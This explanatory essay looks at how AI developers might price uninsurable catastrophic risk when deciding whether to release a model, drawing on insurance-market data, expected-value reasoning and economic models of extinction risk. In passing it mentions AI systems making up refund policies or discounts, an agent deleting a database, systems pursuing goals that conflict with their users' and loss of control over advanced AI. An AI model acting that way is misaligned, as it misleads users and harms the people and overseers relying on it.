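# How AI developers should price uninsurable catastrophic risk when deciding whether to release a model

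## Release decisions and the harms insurers will not cover

After training a model, an AI developer has to decide whether to release it, which means making it available outside the company to selected users, to the public through a service, or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it). Most of the problems that can follow are ordinary, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, an agent deleting a database, or a lawsuit. But a release can also carry a tail risk, a small probability of an outcome far worse than the usual range. The most extreme of these outcomes would cause losses that no insurer would cover in full and no developer could pay for.

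Insurance premiums usually give a rough indication of how much a risk should count against a decision, because an insurer loses money if it sets the price too low. If no insurer will quote a premium for the catastrophic risk of releasing a model, the developer or a regulator has to estimate the price another way.

### What a developer decides

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has to choose a date, a set of users, and safeguards, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests or monitoring that catches abusive accounts. It also decides, sometimes without much thought, whether it will be able to withdraw the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, though that doesn't undo harm already done. Once it publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the model, because copies sit on machines it doesn't control, and the owners of those machines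 can strip out the safeguards. Open-weight models differ enough that Concordia AI, a safety organization, and the Chinese developer Z.AI have written separate guidance for them, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, from the public. It gave early access to organizations that run critical infrastructure so that they could patch their systems first (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 423 security fixes that month, against 258 in all of 2025. Opening the same model to everyone on the first day would have carried a different risk, so a price for tail risk applies to a particular way of releasing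 a model. A developer that compares only "release" with "don't" may be leaving out its best option.

### Which catastrophes are in question

In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways an AI system can cause harm. It may be less capable than its job demands, it may pursue goals that conflict with its user's, or a user may tell it to do harm. They expect failures of capability to become rarer and milder as models improve. Conflicting goals could become more dangerous, since a more capable system does more damage when it pursues the wrong goal. Misuse raises the question of whether the developer should be liable, because a terrorist who builds a weapon with an AI system's help is liable for the damage but has too few assets to be worth suing.

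Trout and colleagues divide harms by size at about $50 billion. The smaller harms include events like the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. The larger ones, which they call societal-scale risks, include AI-enabled bioterrorism, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over advanced systems. By comparison, they estimate US losses at roughly $150 billion from the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion from COVID-19, both in 2026 dollars. Still larger are unbounded harms, for which no one can state a credible upper limit and which extend up to human extinction. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of these harms are, but any developer who puts the chance above zero faces the problem of how to weigh them in a release decision.

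### Two prices for the same risk

The social price of a release's tail risk is the amount the developer should subtract from the release's benefits to account for the harm it could cause to everyone. The private price is the amount the developer itself expects to lose from that harm.

A catastrophe would cost the developer as much as it cost society if the developer were liable for all the harm it caused and could pay for it. Neither condition holds for a large catastrophe. Courts may not trace the damage back to the developer, or may blame the user. A company also cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. The damages it could not pay do not deter it.

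Full insurance would close much of this gap. An insurer that covered the whole loss would charge the developer for the risk in advance, raising its private price toward the social one. The gap would not close completely, because insurance can make the developer less careful and pays only for harms for which the developer is legally liable. The limits of the insurance market therefore matter for the release decision itself, as well as for whether victims are compensated.

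### What makes a risk insurable

Private insurers want many independent losses, a loss they can estimate, a maximum they can bound, and a premium that buyers can afford. A risk is uninsurable if private insurers will not cover it in full at any premium because the loss is too large, too correlated or too hard to estimate. Small losses from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, meet insurers' conditions tolerably well, but very large losses meet them poorly.

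Independence comes first because the economics of insurance rest on it. Take an insurer with 10,000 houses on its books, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. It expects 10 fires and will rarely see more than 20. Now suppose that the houses all stand in one forest and burn together or not at all. The expected number of fires is still 10 a year, but the insurer has to be ready to pay for 10,000 houses at once. In general, for *n* policies whose losses each have variance σ², with correlation ρ between any two, the variance of the average loss is

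σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

Adding policies shrinks the second term toward nothing and never touches the first.

Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one model can hit thousands of policyholders at once. The businesses that build on those models are numerous, and an insurer can exclude losses that start with the underlying model. Frontier developers are harder to pool because there are only a handful of them and they make similar products.

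It is less clear whether anyone can estimate the loss. Actuaries extrapolate from past claims, and there are no past claims for an AI-enabled pandemic. The data that do exist go out of date quickly, because the length of task an AI agent can finish unaided has been doubling about every four months, according to figures Trout and colleagues cite. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, describes insurers as still struggling to quantify AI risk at all.

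Everyday harms from AI seem to be getting rarer relative to use. In an index that Trout and colleagues present, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell about 80 percent over the period. They warn that the data are noisy, and an insurer can infer very little about the chance of a pandemic from a falling rate of bad refunds. Insurers can sometimes price risk accurately with little data, however. Trout and colleagues note that insurers of nuclear power plants priced their risk remarkably well by the 1970s with hardly any accidents to learn from, although nuclear plants did not change substantially every few months, as AI models do.

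The worst-case loss from AI keeps growing. Air Canada had to honor a discount that its chatbot made up in 2022. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google after an AI search summary fabricated a lawsuit against it. Families have filed wrongful death suits against AI developers. A large insurer could easily absorb any of these losses, but nothing in the technology limits how large future ones could be.

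An insurer can limit how much it pays under a policy, and cover for frightening risks is usually available only with such a limit. The limit does not reduce the harm, and victims bear any losses above it. Even a capped policy is pointless for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

An insurer's premium has to cover the average claim and reward the investors whose capital would pay for an unusually bad year. Thousands of independent risks can share the same capital, but a few correlated ones can't. Suppose an insurer promised a single developer $1 trillion, and investors asked for 1 percent a year to back it, a hypothetical and generously low rate. The developer would owe $10 billion a year for the capital alone, whether the chance of a claim was one in a hundred or one in a million. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90 percent of business leaders said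 they needed insurance tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums to get it. This shows demand for ordinary cover, but a 10 percent increase in premiums would not pay for a trillion-dollar policy.

### The insurance market in 2026

US insurers have been reducing their cover for AI even where they could pay the claims. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for the industry, introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies in January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick. General liability is the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional versions. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and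 "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) when they arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third removes cover for injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and fiduciaries. According to aicentral, its wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

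Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US states for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability coverage, and the states approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes four policy interventions to build a market in which insurance speeds up the adoption of AI. Allen worries that the insurers' retreat will slow AI down, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about catastrophe. The two worries are compatible, because insurers can refuse risks they ought to take and also have no way to price the ones that matter most.

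The exclusions' spread is hard to measure, but it is probably uneven and growing. Insurers can file exclusions without adding them to policies. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions right away. In July a vice president at Verisk, ISO's parent company, didn't know how many insurers had adopted the forms. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force by August, and no admitted product (insurance sold under a state's approval) to replace the lost cover. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* finds the exclusions in general liability policies but not in cyber, professional or directors' policies. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), published in November, reports that they are spreading through professional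 "errors and omissions" policies too, and Berkley wrote its form specifically for those lines.

Much AI risk still falls under older policies that never mention it. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent" cover as of March 2026. UK and US practice may be diverging, since Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are writing AI cover into their policies while US carriers remain focused on exclusions.

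New specialist products are filling part of the gap:

- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that a former Anthropic employee and two partners launched in 2025, works with large insurers to cover businesses that meet its safety standards, as The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reported.
- In September 2026 the insurer Beazley added cover for voluntary shutdowns of AI systems and for regulatory penalties, according to Recamara (2026), in *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*.
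- CFC put explicit AI cover into its intellectual property policy the same month, as McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reported.
- Cowbell followed in November with a liability policy for small firms that use AI agents, which Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, described.

Trout and colleagues estimate that specialist AI policies have limits of up to $50 million, and they call the products expensive and often narrow. They think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers pool their data and agree on standards.

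ISO's new exclusions change less than the headlines suggest for the catastrophes at issue in a release decision, because the economy had almost no cover for an AI catastrophe before ISO drafted them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Existing policies also cap what the insurer pays for any single claim.

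### How much cover a developer could buy

Trout estimates that a developer could buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to run to the low billions. Some companies hold several policies, which brings their total coverage into the low tens of billions at the upper end, and he is confident that no company's total exceeds $20 billion.

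The insurers' surplus, the money left after they set aside what they owe, backs all such policies. Trout estimates from 2023 data that the surplus for US property and casualty insurance is around $1.1 trillion. That sum has to absorb losses in bad years for every insured house, car and factory in the country. The total coverage under these policies is far larger, perhaps $30 trillion to $45 trillion by his rough calculation. Insurers can offer that much only because the policies will never all pay out together, and a single event that hit a large share of them would leave insurers unable to pay what they owe.

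Trout, the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for AIUC, an AI insurer with an interest in how this market develops. A note to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. His employer's interest probably matters little for the two capacity figures, since one is a quick survey of very large policies and the other comes from the insurance commissioners' statistics. His argument that governments should make AI developers buy catastrophe cover deserves more suspicion.

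The $20 billion is what one company can assemble for itself, whereas the $50 billion line that Trout and colleagues draw refers to the size of an event, whose cost would fall on many policyholders and insurers. They expect limited private cover below that line and virtually none above it. People with other affiliations hold similar views. Weil and colleagues think that losses in the hundreds of billions may push the limits of insurability, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) starts from the premise that traditional insurance can't handle the extreme risks of frontier AI. Losses too large for traditional insurance would need capital markets, an industry mutual or the state.

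### A worked example

To compare ways of pricing such a risk it helps to hold one case fixed. Every figure in this one is invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Gain to the firm from release | $10 billion |
| Further benefit to users | $20 billion |
| Harm if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion |
| Chance that the release causes it | 1 in 1,000 |
| Range of plausible estimates of that chance | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
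| Most the firm can lose | $200 billion |
| Value of holding the model back | 0 |

The harm is enormous but finite. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct, health-related losses in the United States alone, so the figure represents harm roughly on the scale of a severe pandemic. Extinction is a separate problem because no dollar figure obviously fits it.

The $200 billion represents the most the firm's owners could lose. It falls between Trout's valuations of Anthropic (about $60 billion) and OpenAI (about $300 billion) for the first half of 2025, which are old figures for this industry. Trout puts the market values of Alphabet and Microsoft in the low trillions, so a developer that is part of either company would have more to lose, but still only a fraction of $10 trillion.

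The range of probabilities deliberately spans a factor of 100 because informed people could disagree by that much about the same model, which is also why insurers have trouble with the question.

The least realistic assumption is that holding back a model has a value of zero. This implies that an unreleased model does neither good nor harm inside the company, that waiting has no downside, and that no rival will soon release something similar. It also reduces the many ways of releasing a model to a single option. The simplification makes the first comparisons easier, but some of the conclusions will depend on it.

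If the catastrophe happened, the firm's entire $200 billion would cover 2 percent of the $10 trillion in harm. The most commercial insurance that Trout thinks is available, $20 billion, would cover another 0.2 percent. The entire surplus of the US property and casualty industry would cover 11 percent. After the firm's $200 billion and the $20 billion of insurance were spent, people who had no say in the release would still bear about $9.78 trillion of the loss.

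## Pricing the risk by expected value

The simplest way to price a possible catastrophe is to multiply the harm by its probability. Under the expected-value rule this product is the social price, and a developer should release a model if the total benefit *B* exceeds the probability *p* times the harm *H*:

*B* > *p* × *H*

In the invented example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm is an expected harm of $10 billion. Subtracting that from the $30 billion of benefits leaves society $20 billion better off on average, so the rule is to release. The calculation includes all $9.78 trillion of the harm that would fall on outsiders, as if the firm had to pay it.

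Posner, a US appeals judge who also wrote on economics, reasoned the same way about tsunamis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). If a tsunami like the one that struck the Indian Ocean kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills an average of 2,500 a year. He argued that society should compare the yearly cost of protection with that average, not with the full toll of one disaster.

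Dividing the benefit by the harm gives the break-even probability, above which the rule favors holding the model back. In the example, $30 billion ÷ $10 trillion gives 0.3 percent. A developer that trusts the other figures needs to know only whether the true probability is above or below that. But plausible estimates range from 0.01 percent, which gives a price of $1 billion, to 1 percent, which gives $100 billion. Informed people could therefore apply the rule correctly and still disagree about whether to release the model, which is the problem that rules for disputed probabilities are designed to address.

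### Judging a safeguard

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter would halve the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 2,000 and cost $2 billion in lost usage. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the filter is worth adding. A second filter that halved the chance again would reduce expected harm by only $2.5 billion. If it cost $3 billion, the developer should leave it out, even though $5 billion of expected harm would remain.

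Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) blurred the distinction between the size of a risk and the value of reducing it. He divided what society spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and treated the result as the probability implied by that spending. If the real probability looked higher, he concluded that society should spend more. Parson objected in his review of the book, *The Big One* (2007), that this compares totals when it should compare the effect of each extra dollar. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the disaster would be.

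A safeguard can also reverse the release decision. At a 1 in 100 chance, expected harm is $100 billion and the developer should hold the model back. A safeguard that removed 80 percent of the risk would reduce expected harm to $20 billion, and the benefits of release would then exceed it by $10 billion. The developer should therefore pay up to $10 billion for the safeguard. It shouldn't pay the full $80 billion by which expected harm falls, because without the safeguard it would avoid that harm by not releasing the model.

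### Why follow the rule?

The best-known argument for maximizing an expectation comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. They considered a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
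- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.

They proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how much the person values each outcome.

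Continuity is the hardest axiom to accept when the worst outcome is human extinction. It implies that some chance of extinction is small enough to accept for a modest improvement in life. Many people recoil from that, although they accept a tiny chance of dying when they drive to a shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also describes doubts about completeness, since a reasonable person may have no settled preference between some options.

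The theorem is about utility, but the example adds up dollars, so someone can accept all four axioms without accepting the example's sum. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that an extra ducat means less to a rich man than to a pauper. By the same reasoning, a society that loses $10 trillion at once loses more than a thousand times as much utility as one that loses $10 billion. The correction may be fairly small here. If the $10 trillion all came out of one year's income and were spread evenly over a US economy of about $31 trillion, two standard utility functions would raise the social price from $10 billion to roughly $12 billion or $15 billion. The correction would be much larger if the loss completely ruined a few people.

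The theorem is also about one person's choices, but a release affects billions of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if utility only measures each person's own preferences, there is no clear way to compare one person's utility with another's. Adding up dollars avoids this problem by assuming that a dollar counts equally whoever gains or loses it.

A second argument is that the rule produces good results over many decisions. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent, identical gambles is almost certainly close to the expected value of one. A society that made 1,000 releases like the one in the example would collect $30 trillion in benefits and expect one catastrophe costing $10 trillion.

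Like fire insurance, this averaging needs independent losses. It also requires whoever bears a loss to survive and make later decisions. The firm could not survive a $10 trillion loss, though a society probably could. If the catastrophe were extinction, the first loss would end the series for everyone. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per release, the chance of getting through 100 releases is about 90 percent, falling to about 37 percent for 1,000 releases. A defender of the rule can correctly reply that *H* should include everything the later decisions would have been worth. But the axioms then have to justify the sum, because there is no long run over which to average.

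### Putting deaths into the sum

US agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts this value at $14.2 million in 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not what any particular person's life is worth. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

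Economists can ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or infer it from what they buy and which jobs they take. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages in dangerous jobs. But a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), follows the economist Peter Dorman in denying that workers have been shown to earn more for taking deadlier jobs. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the lives that new clean air rules would save, calling its past estimates too uncertain. Leaving those lives out of the calculation has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

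If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the example's $10 trillion in harm equals about 700,000 deaths with no other damage. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people worldwide. Seven million deaths would equal about $100 trillion in harm, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of that would have a social price of $100 billion, more than three times the benefits of release. The example's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the harm would be no more than $10 trillion.

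The value of a statistical life measures small risks to individuals and is unreliable for large ones. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, call it a local measure and expect people to pay much more per unit of risk when death is likely. At $14.2 million a life, a 1 in 6 chance of death would be worth about $2.4 million, yet few people would play Russian roulette for that sum, and few could pay that much to avoid it. According to slides from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), wealth limits what people can pay to avoid a fatal risk, but the amount they would accept to bear it may have no limit.

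A release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone adds 1 in 1,000 to each person's chance of dying. Parson cites work suggesting that the value of a life stays roughly constant for risks below about that level, so the usual value is defensible here, though at the edge of the range where it applies. It omits any further loss from everyone dying together.

Applying the US figure to 8 billion people values extinction at a loss of about $114 quadrillion. A release with $30 billion of benefits would then break even at an extinction probability of about 1 in 3.8 million. People in poorer countries would pay less to avoid a given risk, but using $2 million per life raises the break-even probability only to about 1 in 530,000. Whether any finite figure can represent extinction is a separate question, to be considered with harms that have no upper bound.

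Shulman and Thornley reach similarly large numbers while counting only American deaths. They consider a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people out of a world population under 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Cutting the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At a deliberately low $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after heavy discounting for a ten-year delay. They estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would reduce the risk by that much for less than $400 billion.

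Their calculation can also price an increase in risk. A release that added the example's 1 in 1,000 (0.1 percentage points) to the chance of such a catastrophe would have a social price of $1.27 trillion for Americans alone if the harm came at once. That is over 40 times the benefits.

Posner tried to avoid sums on this scale. For risks below one in a million, he cut the value of a life by a factor of about 100, to $50,000. He counted 6 billion deaths, doubled that to allow for future lives, and so put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. For a more likely asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people, he used the ordinary value of $2 million per life. That came to $3 quadrillion, five times the cost of extinction. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. The lack of studies on such tiny risks is not evidence that people value their lives less when facing them,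 and people often overestimate tiny risks that they dread.

Posner also used the reduced figure to assess a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which some people feared might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. He estimated the collider's net benefit at $400 million, before counting this risk. He priced a 1 in 10 million chance of annihilation per year at $500 million over ten years, which was more than the benefit. Parson shows that using an upper bound of 1 in 500 million, from physicists at the European laboratory CERN, would cut the cost to $10 million and make the collider worthwhile. He also says that conventional values of life would multiply that cost by 40 to 100, raising it to between $400 million and $1 billion. He concludes that the exercise makes people ask what a project is good for, but that the numbers are too easy to adjust to settle whether to go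 ahead. A developer pricing the risk of its own model has the same freedom to adjust the numbers, and a stronger motive to do so.

Counting future generations can increase the estimated loss almost without limit. Posner doubled the death toll to account for them, while some philosophers count everyone who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley think counting everyone goes too far as a basis for public policy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. For an extinction-level risk, the choice makes little practical difference to a release worth $30 billion, because counting only the deaths of people now alive already puts the break-even probability below one in a million.

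### Jones's models of growth and extinction

The example covers the benefits of one product. Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the benefits of advanced AI as a whole. In the first of the paper's two models, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep running it as long as the extra growth is worth more than the added risk.

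Jones measures the value of a year of life, *v*, as a multiple of a year's consumption. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption but loses 1 percent of *v*, so society should run the AI until *v* reaches 10. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption, so *v* rises and the gamble eventually stops being worthwhile.

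How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, Jones's γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and total utility approaches a ceiling. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. With γ at 3, the total risk falls to 2 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never start, because running the AI is then worthwhile only while *v* is below 5, and *v* is already 6.

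In the second model society faces a single decision. Adopting AI brings a one-time chance of extinction, followed by faster growth and perhaps longer lives. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking:

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% annual growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
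| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or more, even infinite consumption barely raises the acceptable risk, because utility has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more. Halving the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and Jones points out that this gain is in the same units as the extinction risk. If the future is given more weight, the acceptable risk for γ of 2 with infinite consumption falls to 3.1 percent without longer lives. With longer lives it rises to 91.2 percent, because future generations would live longer too.

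The 91.2 percent figure is hard to take as advice. It comes partly from assuming that the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever without AI, which rules out all other medical progress. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and that allowing for this would lower the acceptable risks.

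Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, question the use of γ because it governs both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity will accept, and these preferences need not match. They add that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may decide whether to deploy. A low γ might then predict what developers will do, but that is no reason for everyone else to accept that value.

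None of these percentages is a risk budget for a single release. The example's $30 billion, shared equally among 330 million Americans, comes to about $90 each. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses elsewhere, $90 would compensate for a 1 in 110,000 chance of death. The 4.9 percent in the table is more than 5,000 times as high because it is the risk accepted in exchange for a permanent transformation of the economy.

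A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), takes the development of AI as given. It begins with the point that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. That $100,000 is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. In the model, people give up some consumption now to lower a one-time chance of extinction about ten years later. How much they should give up depends on the size of the risk, the value of their remaining lives, and how effectively spending reduces the risk.

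In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the figure to 29.5 percent of GDP. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 65 percent of runs it was at least 1 percent of GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. In a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

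In one of the cases where Jones finds it best to spend nothing, the risk is 0.1 percent, the same as in the worked example. Shulman and Thornley would pay hundreds of billions of dollars to remove a risk of that size. They and Jones disagree mostly about the cost of safety. In Jones's baseline, removing 0.1 percentage points of risk costs roughly $12 trillion on average, while Shulman and Thornley think $400 billion would be enough. There is little evidence for either figure. A developer may therefore gain more from a credible estimate of how much a particular safeguard reduces the risk than from a better estimate of the risk itself.

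### One group's gains and another's deaths

The expected-value rule allows $30 billion in gains to the firm and its users to outweigh deaths among people who never used the model or agreed to its release. This trade-off doesn't meet the test economists often use to defend such choices, which is that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Nobody can compensate the people a catastrophe kills, and the firm couldn't afford the payments anyway.

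The better reply is to judge the risk before anyone knows who will die. Roads, power stations and vaccines expose people to small risks without each person's consent, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid nearly everything. Most people accept such risks if they get enough in return. Shulman and Thornley argue that policies based on citizens' willingness to pay rarely require them to give up much more than is in their interest. But they are discussing taxpayers who buy safety for themselves, whereas a release exposes people to danger partly for someone else's profit.

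The reply's success depends on how the benefits are spread. Suppose the example's $10 trillion loss consists entirely of deaths, about 700,000, and all 8 billion people are equally exposed. Each person's added chance of dying is about 1 in 11 million, a risk worth $1.25 at the US value. If a billion people use the model, each gets $20 of benefit for that $1.25 of risk and would probably agree to the bargain, but the other 7 billion bear the same risk and get no benefit.

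People would accept about as much to bear a risk this small as they would pay to avoid it, so $1.25 is a reasonable estimate of fair compensation. Paying it to every non-user would cost $8.75 billion, which the firm could cover from its $10 billion gain. If the firm keeps the money, release still has a positive expected value, but 7 billion people bear the risk without compensation.

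## When the possible harm has no upper bound

The worked example fixes the harm from a catastrophe at $10 trillion. Suppose instead that the developer knows only that a catastrophe would cost at least $1 trillion and that worse ones are less likely. Economists often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the harm *H* exceeds *h* trillion dollars is

P(*H* > *h*) = *h*^(−α), for *h* of 1 or more.

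The tail exponent α sets how fast the probability falls as the harm grows. If α is 1, a catastrophe at least ten times as costly is a tenth as likely. If α is above 1, the average harm is α/(α − 1) trillion dollars. At 1.1 that comes to $11 trillion, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe has a social price of $11 billion, and the $30 billion of benefits justify release. They still justify it at 1.05, where the average is $21 trillion, but not at 1.03, where it is $34 trillion. At 1 or below, the average is infinite, and no finite benefit could justify any chance of catastrophe.

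Nobody could tell these cases apart in practice. The median catastrophe costs $1.9 trillion when α is 1.1 and $2 trillion when it is 1. An estimate of α has a standard error of about α/√*n*, where *n* is the number of catastrophes in the data, so telling 1.1 from 1.05 with ordinary statistical confidence would take roughly 1,900 catastrophes, each costing more than $1 trillion.

The Pareto distribution has a fat tail, meaning its extreme probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for global warming that both put the chance of exceeding 4.5°C at about 10 percent. The chance of exceeding 20°C is 0.0045 percent under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7 percent under the fat-tailed one, nearly 400 times as high. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which distribution is right.

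### Weitzman's dismal theorem

It would be convenient if fat tails were only a pessimist's choice of curve. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that they follow from learning about a risk with limited data. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, was writing about global warming, but he put "runaway computer systems" on a short list of other risks with perhaps comparable worst cases. His argument, which he called the dismal theorem, runs as follows in its simplest version:

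1. Let *C* be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let *Y* be its logarithm, so that a very negative *Y* means ruin. Assume that *Y* follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, with a known mean but an unknown standard deviation *s*.
2. Estimate *s* from *n* observations, starting from a prior belief that gives large values of *s* little weight but never rules them out. However many observations there are, some chance remains that the true *s* is much larger than they suggest.
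3. Average the forecast over all the possible values of *s*. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like the normal one in the middle but has fat tails.
4. Assume a standard utility function, in which an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−η). The number η measures risk aversion. Since *C* is e^*Y*, this value equals e^(−η*Y*), which grows exponentially as *Y* falls.
5. Multiply the value of an extra unit by its probability and add up over all outcomes. Toward the ruinous end, the value grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power of *Y*. The sum is infinite.

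More data makes the tail of the probability distribution thinner, but expected harm stays infinite for any finite number of observations. Pindyck points out that, taken literally, this result implies society should give up close to 100 percent of GDP for even a small reduction in the danger.

Weitzman did not recommend that. He made the sum finite by setting a level of consumption below which people die, and he tied that level to a parameter λ. This resembles the value of a statistical life, except that it stands for civilization or life on Earth. The formal theorem is that the sum grows without limit as λ does. With η equal to 2, his model implies that society should pay the following share of its consumption to remove a probability *p* of a life-ending catastrophe:

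λ*p* / (1 + λ*p*)

In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and *p* is 0.5 percent, and the formula gives 83 percent. With the same λ and the release example's *p* of 1 in 1,000, it gives 50 percent. At that *p*, it gives 9 percent if λ is 100, roughly the figure for an ordinary human life, and 91 percent if λ is 10,000. Weitzman thought that λ for civilization should be much higher than 100 but had no way to say how much.

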